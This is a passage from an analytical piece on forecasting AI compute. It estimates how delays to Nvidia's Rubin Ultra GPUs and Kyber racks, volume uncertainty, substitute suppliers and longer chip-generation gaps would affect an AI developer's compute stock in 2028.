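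A customer who can put Rubin Ultra into Nvidia's current rack, Oberon, doesn't have to wait for the Kyber rack. For that customer, the chance of starting on time rises to 54 percent and the average delay falls to about three months. Buildings account for more of that delay than chips do.

| What the forecaster is waiting for | Chance it is on time | Average delay, months |
|---|---|---|
| First Rubin Ultra GPUs | 75% | 1.1 |
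| First Kyber racks | 20% | 10.8 |
| A site that can use only Kyber | 11% | 11.5 |
| A site that can use Oberon racks | 54% | 2.9 |

These figures are for first systems. A large cluster would take longer, as it did with Blackwell.

#### How much compute the delay costs

The delay in a developer's total compute is far smaller than any of the site delays, because Rubin Ultra would be only part of what the developer buys. Suppose the developer planned to raise its compute stock from 1 to 2.3 during 2028, with Rubin Ultra supplying half of the increase in even monthly deliveries. The possible delays would reduce the chip's expected deliveries that year by about 9 percent.

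Volume after launch could be above or below plan. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Nvidia ships 25 percent more than planned, a 35 percent chance that it meets the plan, a 30 percent chance that it ships 25 percent less, and a 15 percent chance that it ships half. The expected volume is then 90 percent of the plan. Including the date slips reduces the expected Rubin Ultra computing power to 82 percent of the plan.

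The smaller package needs no further discount if the forecaster counts dies instead of packages.

If other chips replace half of the missing computing power, the developer's expected stock at the end of 2028 is 2.5 percent below the plan, or 0.4 months behind. If nothing replaces it, the stock is 5 percent below the plan, or 0.7 months behind. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, capability is eventually delayed by about as long as the stock, but by less than half as long if algorithms keep improving despite the shortfall.

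The developer falls further behind than average in the 5 percent of cases where the GPU is nine months late. It ends the year 1.6 months behind if it replaces half of the loss and 3.4 months behind if it replaces none.

The Kyber rack's 11-month delay barely affects a forecast of the world's compute, because these totals count only peak speed. It is the relevant delay, however, for a developer whose next model needs 144 closely linked GPUs.

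### When the discount is wrong

Vendors sometimes beat their own targets, as Nvidia did with its first forecast of Blackwell revenue and TSMC did with its packaging capacity, so a discount that can only lower a forecast is biased. The launch record lists early chips as having no delay, so it can't be used to measure how often chips come early.

But a company that beats its forecast for the next quarter hasn't necessarily kept a promise it made two years earlier. Forecasts should include the possibility of good news in the distribution for volume, as the Rubin Ultra example does. Without it, the developer in that example would be 0.5 to 0.9 months behind instead of 0.4 to 0.7.

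Rival suppliers can also fill a gap in chip supply, as Broadcom did with TPUs while Nvidia was between generations, and developers can rent computing capacity from one another. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

This is a reason to discount the total less, but forecasters can easily overuse it. A forecast that already includes all of Google's planned TPUs can't count them again as replacements for late Nvidia chips. Only output beyond the plan is a replacement, and with memory sold out there may not be much. Renting a data center adds nothing to the world's compute, though it can make up the shortfall for the developer that rents it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the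 end of 2025, so both could still get more by outbidding other users. Their demand probably contributed to the rise of about 30 percent in GPU rental prices in 2026.

The most serious objection applies to forecasts that extend a trend. If the gaps between chip generations start to lengthen, growth slows, and an average of past delays does not capture that. Comparing releases with promised dates can also miss the change, because a maker that plans a longer gap and keeps to it is never late.

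The gaps between first shipments of Nvidia's new architectures have shortened so far. The A100 followed the V100 after 32 months, the H100 followed after 29 and Blackwell after 25. Rubin followed 21 to 23 months after Blackwell, depending on which account of its first shipments is right.

Rubin Ultra's schedule may be less reassuring. Rubin came about 13 months after the B300, close to Nvidia's yearly rhythm. If Rubin Ultra ships in December 2027, it will count as on time even though it will arrive up to 16 months after Rubin. One long gap could be chance, and growth in TPU shipments could hide the gap's effect on the world total for a while.

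A forecaster can assign a separate probability to a longer cycle before it is proven. With 15 months between generations, a developer on the 2.3-fold path falls another 0.9 months behind each year. A 20 percent chance of a 15-month cycle adds about 0.2 months of expected delay per year, or 0.7 months after four years. That equals the whole expected loss from Rubin Ultra if nothing replaces it.
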